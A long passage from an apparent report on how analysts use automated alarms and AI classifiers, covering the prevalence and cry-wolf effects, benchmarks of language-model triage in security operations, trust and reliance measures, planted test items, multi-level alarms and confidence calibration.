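### Missing targets because they are rare

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if no machine has given them a false alarm. Wolfe and colleagues described this prevalence effect in 2005. Roden summarises a later experiment by Sawyer and Hancock, in which 30 people each checked 300 emails for attacks. The share of malicious emails was 1%, 5% or 20%, depending on the group. Accuracy was lowest in the 1% group, which also took longest to respond, so haste is an unlikely explanation. Each member of that group saw only three attacks, so its accuracy was measured from little data.

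Some of these misses may result from a reasonable response to rarity, since under the threshold rule searchers should require more evidence when targets are rarer. But misses in security work are usually much worse than false alarms, so a searcher who adjusts only for rarity will require too much evidence before raising an alarm.

Roden considered his result the opposite of Sawyer and Hancock's. The two results are easier to reconcile than he implies, because an attack designed to be obvious can stand out however rare it is. The prevalence effect is more worrying for targets that are hard to see.

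A hypothetical example shows how the prevalence effect combines with the cry-wolf effect. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 bags at an airport contain a knife, and a program flags 80% of those bags and 5% of the others. The screener gets 508 flagged bags, 8 of which contain a knife, and 9,492 unflagged bags, 2 of which contain a knife.

Among the flagged bags, knives are about 16 times as common as before, which should weaken the prevalence effect. But 98% of the alarms are false, so the cry-wolf effect may replace it. The screener may even discount an alarm twice, once because most alarms are false and again because knives are rare. That would be a mistake, since the PPV of 1.6% already accounts for the rarity of knives. Among the unflagged bags, knives are almost five times rarer than before, and the lack of an alarm gives the screener another reason to expect nothing.

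If a better program flags 98% of the knives, the screener's chance to find one that the program missed drops from once in every 5,000 bags to once in every 50,000. The airport will probably catch more knives, but its screeners will get almost no practice at finding those that the program cannot. They may be poor backup if a smuggler learns how to fool the program. Planting test items in the queue could restore some of that practice. If Roden is right that false alarms teach analysts what normal activity looks like, a filter that removes false alarms also takes away practice at recognizing normal activity.

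### What AI triage removes and what it wrongly closes

Several research groups have tested whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can do the junior analyst's job. Canale's *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) used alarms from a simulated company network. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues replayed four days of recorded activity that included an attack. They tested five common ways of organising a model's investigation, then a design of their own. *SIR-Bench* (2026) reports on its own investigation agent. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tests general-purpose models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, on two small sets of alarms.

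| | True alarms in the test | True alarms wrongly closed | False alarms removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canale | Simulated attacks | 31–44% | 90% |
| Tsegai and colleagues, five common designs | 225 of 1,247 | 40–70% | At least 89% |
| Tsegai and colleagues, own design | 225 of 1,247 | 3% | 99% |
| *SIR-Bench*, own agent | 475 of 794 | 3% | 73% |
| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, GPT-5, first set | 50 of 100 | 4% | 100% |
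| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, GPT-5, second set | 5 of 35 | 20% | 100% |

The two systems tested by their own designers missed only 3% of the true alarms. Most of the general-purpose approaches did much worse. GPT-5 did well on the first small set but missed one of the five true alarms in the second. With so few alarms, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 70%.

The best result also looks less impressive given what the test contained. Two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alarms in Tsegai and colleagues' sample, and no harmless ones. Escalating every alarm from those two rules and closing the rest would have caught 98% of the attack alarms with no false alarms, slightly better than the new design. Nobody could have known this in advance, but it means the score mostly reflects how a system handles an attacker noisily probing a web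 server. Only two alarms concerned an intruder gaining extra privileges on a machine, so a system that missed both would lose less than one percentage point.

The records of the models' investigations show that when a model searched for related activity and found nothing, it tended to treat the empty result as evidence that the alarm was harmless. In such cases, four of the five common designs closed at least 88% of the attack alarms. Asking a model to review its own decision made the results worse. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong.

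Tests on real companies' alarms have a different weakness, which is that they count only the attacks somebody discovered. Roelofs (2024) reports that a model combining alarms at a company with over 50,000 employees found all 592 known attacks with only two false positives, but it may have missed attacks that nobody discovered. Test sets with labelled launchers have the same limitation.

The effect of AI triage on an analyst's queue depends on how rare true alarms are. Suppose ten of 1,000 alarms are true. At the rates Canale measured, about 105 alarms would remain, six or seven of them true at best. The PPV would rise from 1% to about 6%, which would probably please the analysts, but the model would have closed three or four alarms about real attacks. At the rates in *SIR-Bench*, nearly all ten true alarms would remain, along with more than 260 false ones.

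Human analysts also dismiss true alarms, so AI classifiers should be compared with them rather than with perfection. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of one security operations centre real alarms from that centre. The employees judged 83% of them correctly but could rarely give a correct justification. The 83% is hard to compare with the AI results without knowing the mix of alarms.

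Analysts who keep the final decision still have to judge the model's advice. Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, report that people who received misleading advice early in a simulated triage task kept overriding the system after its advice improved. People who received good advice early came to accept it almost automatically, and confident wording made acceptance more likely. The finding is plausible but uncertain, because the paper also states that everyone saw the same alarms in the same order, so it is unclear how some people received bad advice earlier than others.

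A centre can check the alarms its model closes by having analysts examine a random sample of them. In the example with Canale's rates, 1,000 closed alarms would contain about three to five real attacks, so a sample of that size would probably reveal at least one. This check is far more productive than searching unflagged satellite tiles at random, because at least one detector has already flagged the activity behind each closed alarm. It would still miss any attack that never raised an alarm.

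## Measuring trust and reliance, in studies and in daily use

Whether analysts trust a classifier too much depends on how reliable it is, so a measure of calibration has to compare their trust with its reliability. Many common measures describe only the people using the classifier.

### Trust questionnaires

The most widely used trust questionnaire comes from Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000). People use a scale from 1 to 7 to rate 12 statements, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system". Five of the statements express distrust and seven express trust. Researchers usually reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all 12 into one score.

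Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’*, found that the original scale is skewed towards positive ratings. They counted at least 100 reports that had used it unaltered. If the skew adds half a point to every score, a comparison between two classifiers is still fair, but a unit with an average score of 4.3, just above the midpoint, can't conclude that its analysts trust the classifier. Expert reviewers for a George Mason University database of such scales point out that Jian and colleagues tested single words, although the final scale consists of whole statements, and that it is unclear whether they tested the statements.

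A single score also assumes that distrust is simply the opposite of trust. Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, had 1,485 people watch and rate interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI, and found that the answers fitted two separate factors better than one. The Army Research Laboratory (2024) has also reanalysed trust data with a two-factor model. The difference matters for anyone who reads the scores. An analyst who rates all 12 statements 6 is both confident and suspicious, and scores 4.3. One who rates them all 2 has hardly any opinion, and scores 3.7. The two look much alike until someone separates the trust items from the distrust items. (Either analyst may also have stopped reading the questions.)

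Even a sound scale may predict behaviour badly. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, people with higher trust scores followed the AI's advice more often. The correlation was 0.43, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation. But participants were in groups that saw different kinds of explanation, or none, and within each group the correlation was negative, though in one it was too weak to be reliable. These results can both be true if the groups with higher average trust also followed more advice on average. One participant's comment suggests why less trusting people within a group might have agreed with the AI more: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". If the advice was usually right, checking would often have led this person to agree with it.

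Most studies have participants rate their trust once, at the end. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people did 40 trials of a memory task with an automated aid and rated their trust after each one. Their ratings changed with the outcome of the trial they had just finished, so a single rating at the end of a shift may mostly reflect the last few alarms.

A more useful question for judging calibration is "Of the next 100 alarms in forest, how many will be true?" The answer can be compared directly with the PPV. An analyst who says 40 when the real figure is 10 expects 30 too many true alarms. In Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment, such estimates also predicted responses better than trust ratings did. A unit should ask separately about each kind of terrain and about unflagged pictures.

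### Response rates, response times and the person's own threshold

The simplest behavioural measures are two rates:

Compliance rate = alarms the person acts on / all alarms

Reliance rate = silent cases the person leaves alone / all silent cases

An experimenter who knows which alarms were true can split the compliance rate into the share of true alarms acted on, which should be high, and the share of false alarms acted on, which should be low. An overall rate of 60% can't be judged good or bad on its own.

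Response time is easy to record, but its average can mislead because it leaves out unanswered alarms. Suppose an analyst used to answer clear alarms in 20 seconds and doubtful ones in 60, and now ignores the doubtful ones. The average falls to 20 seconds, even though the analyst answers clear alarms no faster than before. A report on response times should therefore account for unanswered alarms, for example by giving the share of all alarms answered within two minutes.

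Signal detection theory can separate how well a person recognises targets from how readily the person reports one. The hit rate is the share of targets the person reports, and the false-report rate is the share of target-free pictures in which the person reports a target. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Then:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-report rate)

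c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false-report rate))

The first figure is the person's own sensitivity. The second is bias, which is negative for people who report targets readily and positive for people who hold back. Calculating both after alarms and again after silences shows how far the classifier moves the person's threshold. In an invented test, half of the pictures show a launcher, and the classifier's alarms and silences are each right 80% of the time:

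| | After an alarm | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers the analyst reports | 84% | 50% |
| Target-free pictures the analyst reports | 31% | 7% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Bias (c) | −0.25 | 0.74 |

The analyst recognises launchers equally well after an alarm and after silence, but sets the threshold about 1.0 lower after an alarm. The odds of a launcher are 4 to 1 after an alarm and 1 to 4 after silence, so they differ by a factor of 16. By Bayes' rule, the ideal shift is the natural logarithm of 16 divided by d', or about 1.85, so this analyst uses the classifier a little over half as much as would be best. A shift of zero would mean ignoring the classifier, and a shift of 3 would mean following it too closely. The relative harm of misses and false alarms doesn't affect the ideal shift, because it moves both thresholds by the same amount.

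### Two ratios for following advice

Another approach looks at individual decisions. The person answers first, sees the machine's advice, and may then change the answer, so researchers can see whether the advice had an effect. Raees and Papangelis found this procedure in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. An older method counts any wrong final answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person gave that answer before seeing the advice.

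Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two ratios that leave such cases out:

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to right advice / all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers kept / all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Suppose a person judges whether pictures show a launcher, and the AI's advice contradicts the person's first answer on 100 of them. The advice is right on 60 of these pictures, and the person switches on 45 of the 60, for a RAIR of 0.75. The advice is wrong on the other 40, and the person keeps the first answer on 20 of them, for an RSR of 0.50. The table compares this person with three people who ignore the individual pictures.

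| | RAIR | RSR | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person in the example | 0.75 | 0.50 | 65 |
| Always switches | 1.00 | 0.00 | 60 |
| Never switches | 0.00 | 1.00 | 40 |
| Switches in 65 cases picked at random | 0.65 | 0.35 | 53 |

Neither ratio is enough alone, because always switching gives a perfect score on the first and never switching gives a perfect score on the second. Their sum is more informative. It is exactly 1 for all three inattentive people and 1.25 for the person in the example, who can to some extent tell right advice from wrong. Someone who could always tell would score 2.

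In practice, one ratio can improve while the other worsens. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations containing examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that pointed to features of the case, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. Reporting only RAIR would have made examples look like a clear improvement.

A single overall percentage can hide the same thing. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations seem to have made people follow advice more in general, which is enough to raise the overall share when most advice is right.

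Both ratios need a lot of data. With 20 successes in 40 cases, the person's true RSR could plausibly be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.65. If the person and the classifier disagree about one picture in ten, it takes 1,000 pictures to collect 100 disagreements. The ratios also need the person's first answer, which analysts at work rarely write down before looking at the red box. Making them write it down may encourage them to defend it.

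Researchers still have no standard way to score reliance. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis found, ten used the older method, ten used Schemmer's, and two classified the technology's influence on the final decision as beneficial or detrimental. The participants in 20 of the studies were novices, so researchers have mostly used even the best measures on people who don't do the task for a living.

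### Comparison with the best possible user

Many researchers, including Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), hold people to the demanding standard of following advice if and only if it is correct. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares people with someone who makes the best possible use of the same information.

Suppose 50 of the 100 disagreements concern clear pictures, for which the advice is right 45 times, and 50 concern hazy ones, for which it is right 15 times. Assume the pictures contain no other clue to whether the advice is right. The best user switches for every clear picture and never for a hazy one, and gets 45 + 35 = 80 right. Guo and colleagues call this score the rational benchmark. The rational baseline is the better score of always switching and never switching, which is 60 here. The difference of 20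 is the most a person can add by choosing when to follow the advice.

The person in the example gets 65, and so loses 15 of those 20 points. To see why, Guo and colleagues imagine a user who switches equally often but picks the best cases. The person switched 65 times. An ideal user with 65 switches would spend 50 on the clear pictures and the other 15 on hazy ones, and would get about 74 right. The loss then splits in two:

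- Reliance loss, from switching too often or too rarely: (80 − 74)/20 = 30% of the possible gain
- Discrimination loss, from switching in the wrong cases: (74 − 65)/20 = 45% of the possible gain

This person relies on the classifier too much, switching 65 times when the best user would switch 50 times. But just telling the person to switch less might make things worse. If the person dropped 15 switches at random, about ten of them would have been right and five wrong, and the score would fall from 65 to about 59. The person would do better to learn to distrust the advice about hazy pictures.

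Guo and colleagues found this pattern in an earlier experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. People did follow it more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In a second experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained almost nothing by also consulting the participants' judgement, so an experiment like that can't show whether people and machines do better together.

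The method's weak point is its benchmark. When every case is unique, researchers can't observe how often the advice is right in identical cases. Guo and colleagues' main calculation treats the observed outcomes as if the ideal user could have known them, which sets the benchmark too high and can inflate the discrimination loss. They report that a more cautious calculation, which groups similar cases, supports the same conclusions.

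*Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) measures calibration more simply, as the reward a team lost by not choosing the best opinion each time. In the invented example, one of the two answers is always right, so the best total is 100 and the loss is 35. But the team could not have avoided 20 of those 35 errors with the information it had. Henrique and Santos acknowledge that their measure works only once the outcomes are known.

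### Counting the same evidence twice

The ideal shift of 1.85 in the threshold example assumed that the analyst and the classifier make their errors independently, but they often respond to the same features. Suppose the odds of a launcher are even, and the analyst then notices a long cylinder on a vehicle, which raises them to 3 to 1. The same cylinder triggers the classifier's alarm. An analyst who treats the alarm as fresh evidence of equal strength will multiply by 3 again and arrive at 9 to 1, although the alarm adds no information and the odds are still 3 to 1. An analyst who knows how accurate the classifier is can still make this mistake by not knowing which features it uses, though an observer would probably call it overtrust.

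Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, built a model that separates these explanations. It expresses evidence as the logarithm of the odds, so that independent pieces of evidence add up, and the person decides by the sign of a weighted sum:

Judgement = weight on own evidence × own evidence + weight on AI × AI's evidence

The ideal weights depend on the overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. A person can get the weights wrong by ignoring the overlap or by giving the AI's evidence too much or too little weight in general. Kong and colleagues call this general weighting trust and set it at 1 for a person who applies no extra discount or bonus. They infer this number from people's decisions, so it doesn't measure trust as an attitude.

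In the model, people who ignore the overlap, and so count some evidence twice, can be less accurate with advice than alone. With a trust of 1, this can happen once the overlap exceeds 50%. At an overlap of 90%, the advice lowers accuracy unless the AI's evidence is at least 80% as strong as the person's own. With a trust of 0.5, advice can lower accuracy only when the overlap exceeds 75%. Undertrust can therefore protect people who count evidence twice, and a unit that corrected only the undertrust could make their decisions worse.

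Kong and colleagues applied the model to data from an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two language models from 2024, GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. Estimated trust was 0.285, meaning that people gave the AI's evidence little more than a quarter of its ideal weight. The estimated overlap between people's evidence and the AI's was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. With so little shared evidence, Kong and colleagues could not estimate precisely how well people avoided counting it twice.

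The low figure doesn't prove that people should have trusted the AI more. Kong and colleagues measured the strength of the AI's evidence by its accuracy over up to 50 attempts at each question, a record the participants never saw. A simulated rule that used this record and people's stated confidence would have raised accuracy with GPT-4o from 85.1% to 87.7%. With Llama, the same rule was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the real participants, probably because they could read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning.

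### What one session misses

All of these measures can change as people get used to a system. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They define four effects. To illustrate them, suppose a unit's analysts find 70% of launchers without a classifier. Analysts who get the classifier for the first time today find 80%, and those who have had it for three months find 74%.

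| Effect | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use today against no use | +10 points |
| Habituation | Three months' use against first use today | −6 points |
| Global | Three months' use against no use | +4 points |
| Skilling | Classifier removed after three months (65% found) against no use | −5 points |

A one-session study would report only the ten points and miss the last row, in which the analysts have become worse at finding launchers by themselves. "Habituation" here means any change that comes from repeated use, including useful learning, and not only a weakening response to a repeated signal. A negative figure can mean either that people have begun to accept everything or that they have begun to ignore everything, and Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which.

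A common trial design, which randomly decides for each case whether the person sees the advice, can also mislead. Participants get advice in perhaps half of their cases, so any alarm fatigue builds up more slowly than it would in full use, and the system looks better than it will be. Wang and Baiocchi propose that some people always have the classifier, some never do, and the rest gain or lose it at staggered times. In their simulation of moderately growing automation bias, this design needed more than 800 decision-makers before it estimated the average effect more accurately than the simpler one. A unit with ten analysts can't run such a trial, but it can test them with and without the classifier in the first week, then repeat the same kind of test after three months.

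### Logs, alarm-rate limits and approval times

A log is the easiest thing to collect at work. For each alarm, the software can record the type, the terrain, the score, how long the picture was open, whether the analyst enlarged it and what the analyst decided. The unit can then calculate compliance and response time for each type of alarm and each analyst. If compliance with alarms in snow falls from 50% to 10% in January while compliance with other types stays level, the change is specific to snow. The log can't show whether the analysts have become careless or have correctly noticed that the classifier now mistakes sheds for launchers.

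Records of use also can't show what people were thinking. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), on conversations with language models, notes that records show what users say next but little of their private beliefs or later decisions. An analyst who closes an alarm may have judged it false, or may have phoned a colleague who is already watching the site.

Industrial standards offer a quick check for overload. ISA-18.2, an American standard for alarm systems in plants such as refineries, treats an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes as very likely acceptable and about two as the most an operator can manage. More than ten in ten minutes counts as a flood. The unit with three analysts on eight-hour shifts would get about two alarms per analyst every ten minutes at setting B and more than 14 at setting A, which is a continuous flood. The comparison is loose, because a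 plant operator often has to act at once while an analyst can leave a picture in a queue. The limits also ignore whether alarms are true, so a classifier can meet them by missing most of the launchers.

Approval times can show that an analyst decided too quickly to have read the material. If each alarm comes with a 400-word summary, a person reading at about 240 words a minute needs 100 seconds to read it. A run of approvals after 15 seconds means that the analyst didn't read the summaries. It doesn't prove that the decisions were wrong, since the picture may have been obvious. Other warning signs are an approval rate close to 100%, approval times that are the same for easy and hard cases, and approvals that speed up towards the end of a shift. Long approval times are weaker evidence of care, because the analyst may have been away from the screen. A minimum time before the "approve" button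 works will lengthen approval times but won't necessarily make analysts read the summaries.

### Planted test items

Logs do not record the right answers, so a unit can add test cases whose answers it already knows. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine's software inserts an image of a knife, gun or bomb into the picture of a real passenger's bag. After the screener decides, a message explains that it was a test.

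A planted item measures different things depending on where it enters the process. If the imagery unit adds pictures of launchers before the classifier runs, it tests the classifier and the analyst together. Pictures with a correct red box, added to the queue, test whether analysts still accept true alarms. A red box around a known lorry tests for automation bias. A launcher without a box, placed among pictures that an analyst is due to examine, tests whether analysts rely on the absence of a box. With enough items of each kind, the unit can calculate hit rates, thresholds and Schemmer's two ratios during ordinary work.

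It takes time to collect enough results to measure an analyst's detection rate precisely. An analyst who finds 40 of 50 planted launchers has a measured rate of 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 67% to 89%. At one planted item per working day, 50 items take about ten weeks.

The results apply only to targets like the planted ones. A unit can plant only launchers that it knows how to picture, so a good score doesn't show how well analysts would spot launchers hidden by a new type of camouflage. Staff may also learn to spot the artificial edges of an inserted image. The tests also make targets more common, which changes the conditions they are meant to measure. If real targets appear once in 1,000 pictures and planted ones once in 50, the score measures how analysts perform when they see a target about once in 50 pictures. Where real threats are extremely rare, nearly every threat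 a screener finds will be a test, and the screener may react to a real one with less urgency. In military work, the software must also remove a planted launcher before anyone outside the unit acts on it.

### Second reviews and late answers

In a blind second review, another analyst judges the same picture without seeing the classifier's output or the first analyst's decision. The sample has to mix flagged and unflagged pictures, because otherwise the second analyst can guess that the classifier flagged every picture.

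Such a review can measure the influence of the red box even when nobody knows the correct answer. Suppose that analysts who see the box report a launcher in 60% of flagged pictures, while blind reviewers report one in 35% of the same pictures. If the two groups have equal skill and equal time, the box probably accounts for most of the 25-point gap. That influence could be good or bad, since the classifier may have detected something that people miss. If an analyst and a blind reviewer are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a verdict they share is right almost 99% of the time. But an inflatable decoy that fools one will probably fool the other, so their agreement does not prove that the verdict is correct.

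Sometimes the correct answer becomes known later, but usually for only some of the cases. Suppose that the 100 disagreements in the earlier example were all alarms about vehicles that the analyst first took for lorries. The analyst then accepted 65 of the alarms, and the unit sent a drone to check each of those, finding that 20 were false. It did not check the 35 alarms that the analyst rejected, so it never learned that 15 of them were launchers. On this evidence, the unit would conclude that its analyst trusts the classifier too much and would not suspect that the analyst also rejects correct alarms. Sending the drone to a random 20 of the rejected sites would reveal eight or nine launchers on average, if they were still there. The unit would wrongly record any launcher that had driven off as a false alarm.

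## What to show with an alarm, and how to train people to use it

Once a unit has measured how its analysts misuse a classifier, the easiest thing to change is often the alarm itself. A plain red box doesn't show analysts how strong the evidence is.

### Alarms in several levels

In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed likelihood alarms, which use at least two thresholds to show how likely the event is. A picture that passes only the lower threshold might get a yellow box, and one that passes both might get a red box. If the imagery unit used settings A and B as its two thresholds, analysts would get 280 red boxes a day, of which 80 are true, and 1,813 yellow boxes, of which 15 are true.

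In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (2014), Wiczorek and Manzey tested the idea on 60 students in their simulated chemical plant. Some students had a plain red alarm with a PPV of 43%. Others had the same alarms split into red ones with a PPV of 88% and yellow ones with a PPV of 29%. When students could not check the alarms, those with the plain alarm answered about 70% of them, while those with two colours answered 99% of the red alarms and 31% of the yellow. The students with two colours also trusted their system more and completed more orders in their other task.

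The two colours saved students work but probably didn't help them find more faulty containers. If students chose at random among alarms of the same colour, those with the plain alarm answered about 20 true alarms and 27 false ones, while those with two colours answered about 19 and 13. When students could check the alarms, they made equally accurate decisions with both systems, but the two colours again saved time. Students checked 92% of both the plain and the yellow alarms, but only 37% of the red ones.

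Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk added a third level in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*. Their 44 students had no way to check the alarms, but after a practice block the experimenters told them exactly how often each colour was right. The table shows the average number of alarms of each colour that students answered, with the PPV in brackets.

| | Red | Amber | Yellow |
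|---|---|---|---|
| One level | 38 of 68 (43%) | – | – |
| Two levels | 16 of 16 (88%) | – | 12 of 52 (29%) |
| Three levels | 16 of 16 (88%) | 12 of 18 (50%) | 1 of 34 (18%) |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with each added alarm level, mainly because they repaired fewer containers that weren't faulty. The number of faulty containers they missed did not differ significantly. About six of the 34 yellow alarms were true, so students who ignored nearly all of them left about a fifth of the 30 faulty containers unrepaired. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that the students may have treated yellow like green, which would turn the three-level alarm into a two-level alarm with a higher threshold.

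A later experiment, *Do we really need more stages?*, tested this possibility by including a plain alarm with that higher threshold. Compared with a plain low-threshold alarm, only this strict alarm and the three-level one improved how well person and machine together told faulty containers from sound ones. Students also missed the fewest faults with the strict alarm, although it flagged only about 23 of the 30 faulty containers and the others flagged 29. However, the strict alarm had a PPV of 69%, and the imagery unit could reach that only by missing far more than seven launchers in 30.

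The evidence for extra levels is also somewhat mixed. Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from an extra level in their cockpit alert. Wiczorek and Manzey object that its levels showed how close two aircraft would come, not how likely a conflict was. They also point out that the original experiment by Sorkin and his colleagues had only four participants.

For rare targets, the lowest alarm level is likely to be the main problem. Students ignored yellow alarms that were right 18% of the time, and the imagery unit's yellow boxes would be right less than 1% of the time. If analysts ignored them too, the unit would be working at setting B while reporting the sensitivity of setting A. But the yellow boxes may be worth checking, because at two minutes each they would take about four hours per launcher found, far less than the 100 hours the unit was willing to spend in the earlier example. The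 unit should either assign somebody to check the yellow boxes or take them off the screen.

### Calibrating the scores

Colours throw away some of the information in a score, so a unit may prefer to show the number. That helps only if 0.9 means something close to 90%. To calibrate the scores, the unit needs pictures with known answers that played no part in training the classifier. It sorts them into bins by score, counts the launchers in each bin and replaces the old score with the share it finds. In this invented example, the scores are much too high:

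| Original score | Pictures | Launchers | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 | 200 | 60 | 0.30 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 300 | 30 | 0.10 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 500 | 10 | 0.02 |

Expected calibration error, a common measure of miscalibration, is the average gap between score and outcome across the bins, weighted by the number of pictures in each. If we use the midpoint of each bin as its score, the error here is 72 percentage points.

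Bins are crude, because a picture that scores 0.899 gets a very different calibrated score from one that scores 0.901. Platt scaling fits a smooth S-shaped curve instead. Isotonic regression fits any curve that never falls as the original score rises. It can correct more kinds of distortion, but with little data it may fit chance variation. This is a serious problem when targets are rare, because with only ten launchers in the lowest bin, the true share could plausibly be from 1% to 4%.

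Calibration can't make the classifier better at telling launchers from lorries, since Platt scaling and isotonic regression never reverse the order of two pictures. A calibrated score can also be right on average but wrong in each kind of terrain. For example, a score of 0.5 may be correct for the region as a whole even if the chance of a launcher at that score is 90% in desert and 10% in forest. The unit should therefore check calibration separately for each kind of terrain where it has enough launchers to do so.

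### What people do with a confidence score

In an early experiment, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) showed people the model's confidence in each prediction. According to the summary in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025), this helped people match their trust to the model's performance, but was not enough to improve the joint decisions. For decisions to improve, people also needed to know something that could make up for the model's errors. An analyst who sees a score of 0.5 knows to be careful, but can't correct the model if the picture is too blurred to judge.

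Nizri and colleagues then tested whether calibrating the scores changes what people do. In one experiment, 150 online workers saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 workers played bank officers. They rated each loan application before and after seeing the predicted chance of repayment, and gained or lost money depending on the outcome. Everyone saw 20 cases and learned how each turned out.

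Calibration reduced the average gap between scores and outcomes from nine percentage points to one for rain, and from six to one for loans. It made no clear difference to people's trust ratings, or to how closely their decisions followed the scores.

But the original scores were off by only nine points, or fewer than two cases in 20, which is too small a difference to expect people to notice. They did give their lowest trust ratings to a version in which the outcomes were random, so they could recognise a useless forecast. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about a program as badly calibrated as the one in the invented example, whose scores of 0.7 and above were right 10% of the time.

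A second correction had more effect. According to prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. If p is the probability on the screen, a standard formula for the probability that people act on is:

Felt probability = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The constant γ sets the strength of the distortion. Nizri and colleagues used a value of 0.71, taken from a survey of Americans. At that value, a displayed 90% feels like 79%, and a displayed 1% feels like almost 4%. The software can reverse the distortion by displaying 90% when the calibrated score is 79%. In both experiments, people's decisions followed the scores more closely with this correction than with calibration alone, though their trust ratings did not change.

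People who follow the scores more closely do not necessarily make better decisions. Nizri and colleagues do cite work by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) in which overstating a model's confidence improved people's accuracy. But in daily use, an analyst who keeps a tally will find that alarms marked 90% are true 79% of the time, and may reasonably decide that the software exaggerates. The correction is also wrong for rare targets, because it lowers probabilities that are already small. It would display a 4% chance of a launcher as about 1%, which could discourage analysts from checking a picture that is well worth the two minutes.

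### Showing how much harm each error does

An analyst who sees a well-calibrated score of 0.10 may still close the alarm, because 10% sounds low. Under the threshold rule, closing it is a mistake if a miss is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm. Chowdhury and Tanvir therefore proposed a display for security operations centres that shows the calibrated score with a recommendation based on their threshold of 0.0909.

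Chowdhury and Tanvir simulated triage with this display and two others. The first showed only a label and escalated alarms above a raw score of 0.5. The second showed the raw, uncalibrated score, and they assumed that analysts would escalate only alarms above 0.7. They ran each version with two detection models, logistic regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

| | Missed attacks | False alarms |
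|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, label only | 23,693 | 12,959 |
| Logistic regression, raw score | 32,490 | 9,285 |
| Logistic regression, cost-based recommendation | 2,286 | 20,396 |
| Random forest, label only | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Random forest, raw score | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| Random forest, cost-based recommendation | 77 | 18,007 |

The recommendation prevented most of the misses and raised false alarms by half or more. Chowdhury and Tanvir conclude that misaligned confidence displays substantially increase misses, but this was true for only one of their models. With the random forest, showing the raw score instead of the label added 109 misses and removed over 4,000 false alarms. By their own weighting, in which a miss counts as much as ten false alarms, the raw score did slightly better than the label.

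The simulated analysts were fixed rules, so the whole difference comes from the thresholds and calibration. The simulation did not test whether real analysts who see raw scores wait for a score of 0.7, or whether they would accept a recommendation to escalate an alarm that is 90% likely to be false. It also left out how thousands of extra false alarms over a month would affect them. Chowdhury and Tanvir plan to have 25 students and 15 practitioners triage the same alarms with each display. That study could show whether people accept the recommendations at first, but it includes no period of use long enough for alarm fatigue to build up.

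### Telling people where the system is weak

A single overall accuracy figure doesn't help an analyst choose between alarms. In the desert and forest example, using a separate accuracy figure for each terrain would have cut the errors from 100 to 20.

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tested this kind of information on 272 people recruited online. Participants read a few facts about a person, such as age, education and working hours, and judged whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. Four of the five groups of participants had an AI helper that was right 80% of the time. To find its weak areas, the researchers trained a second model to predict which cases the helper got wrong. This model sorted the people being judged into groups with similar features, and the display showed the helper's accuracy for the person's group, such as 82.5%.

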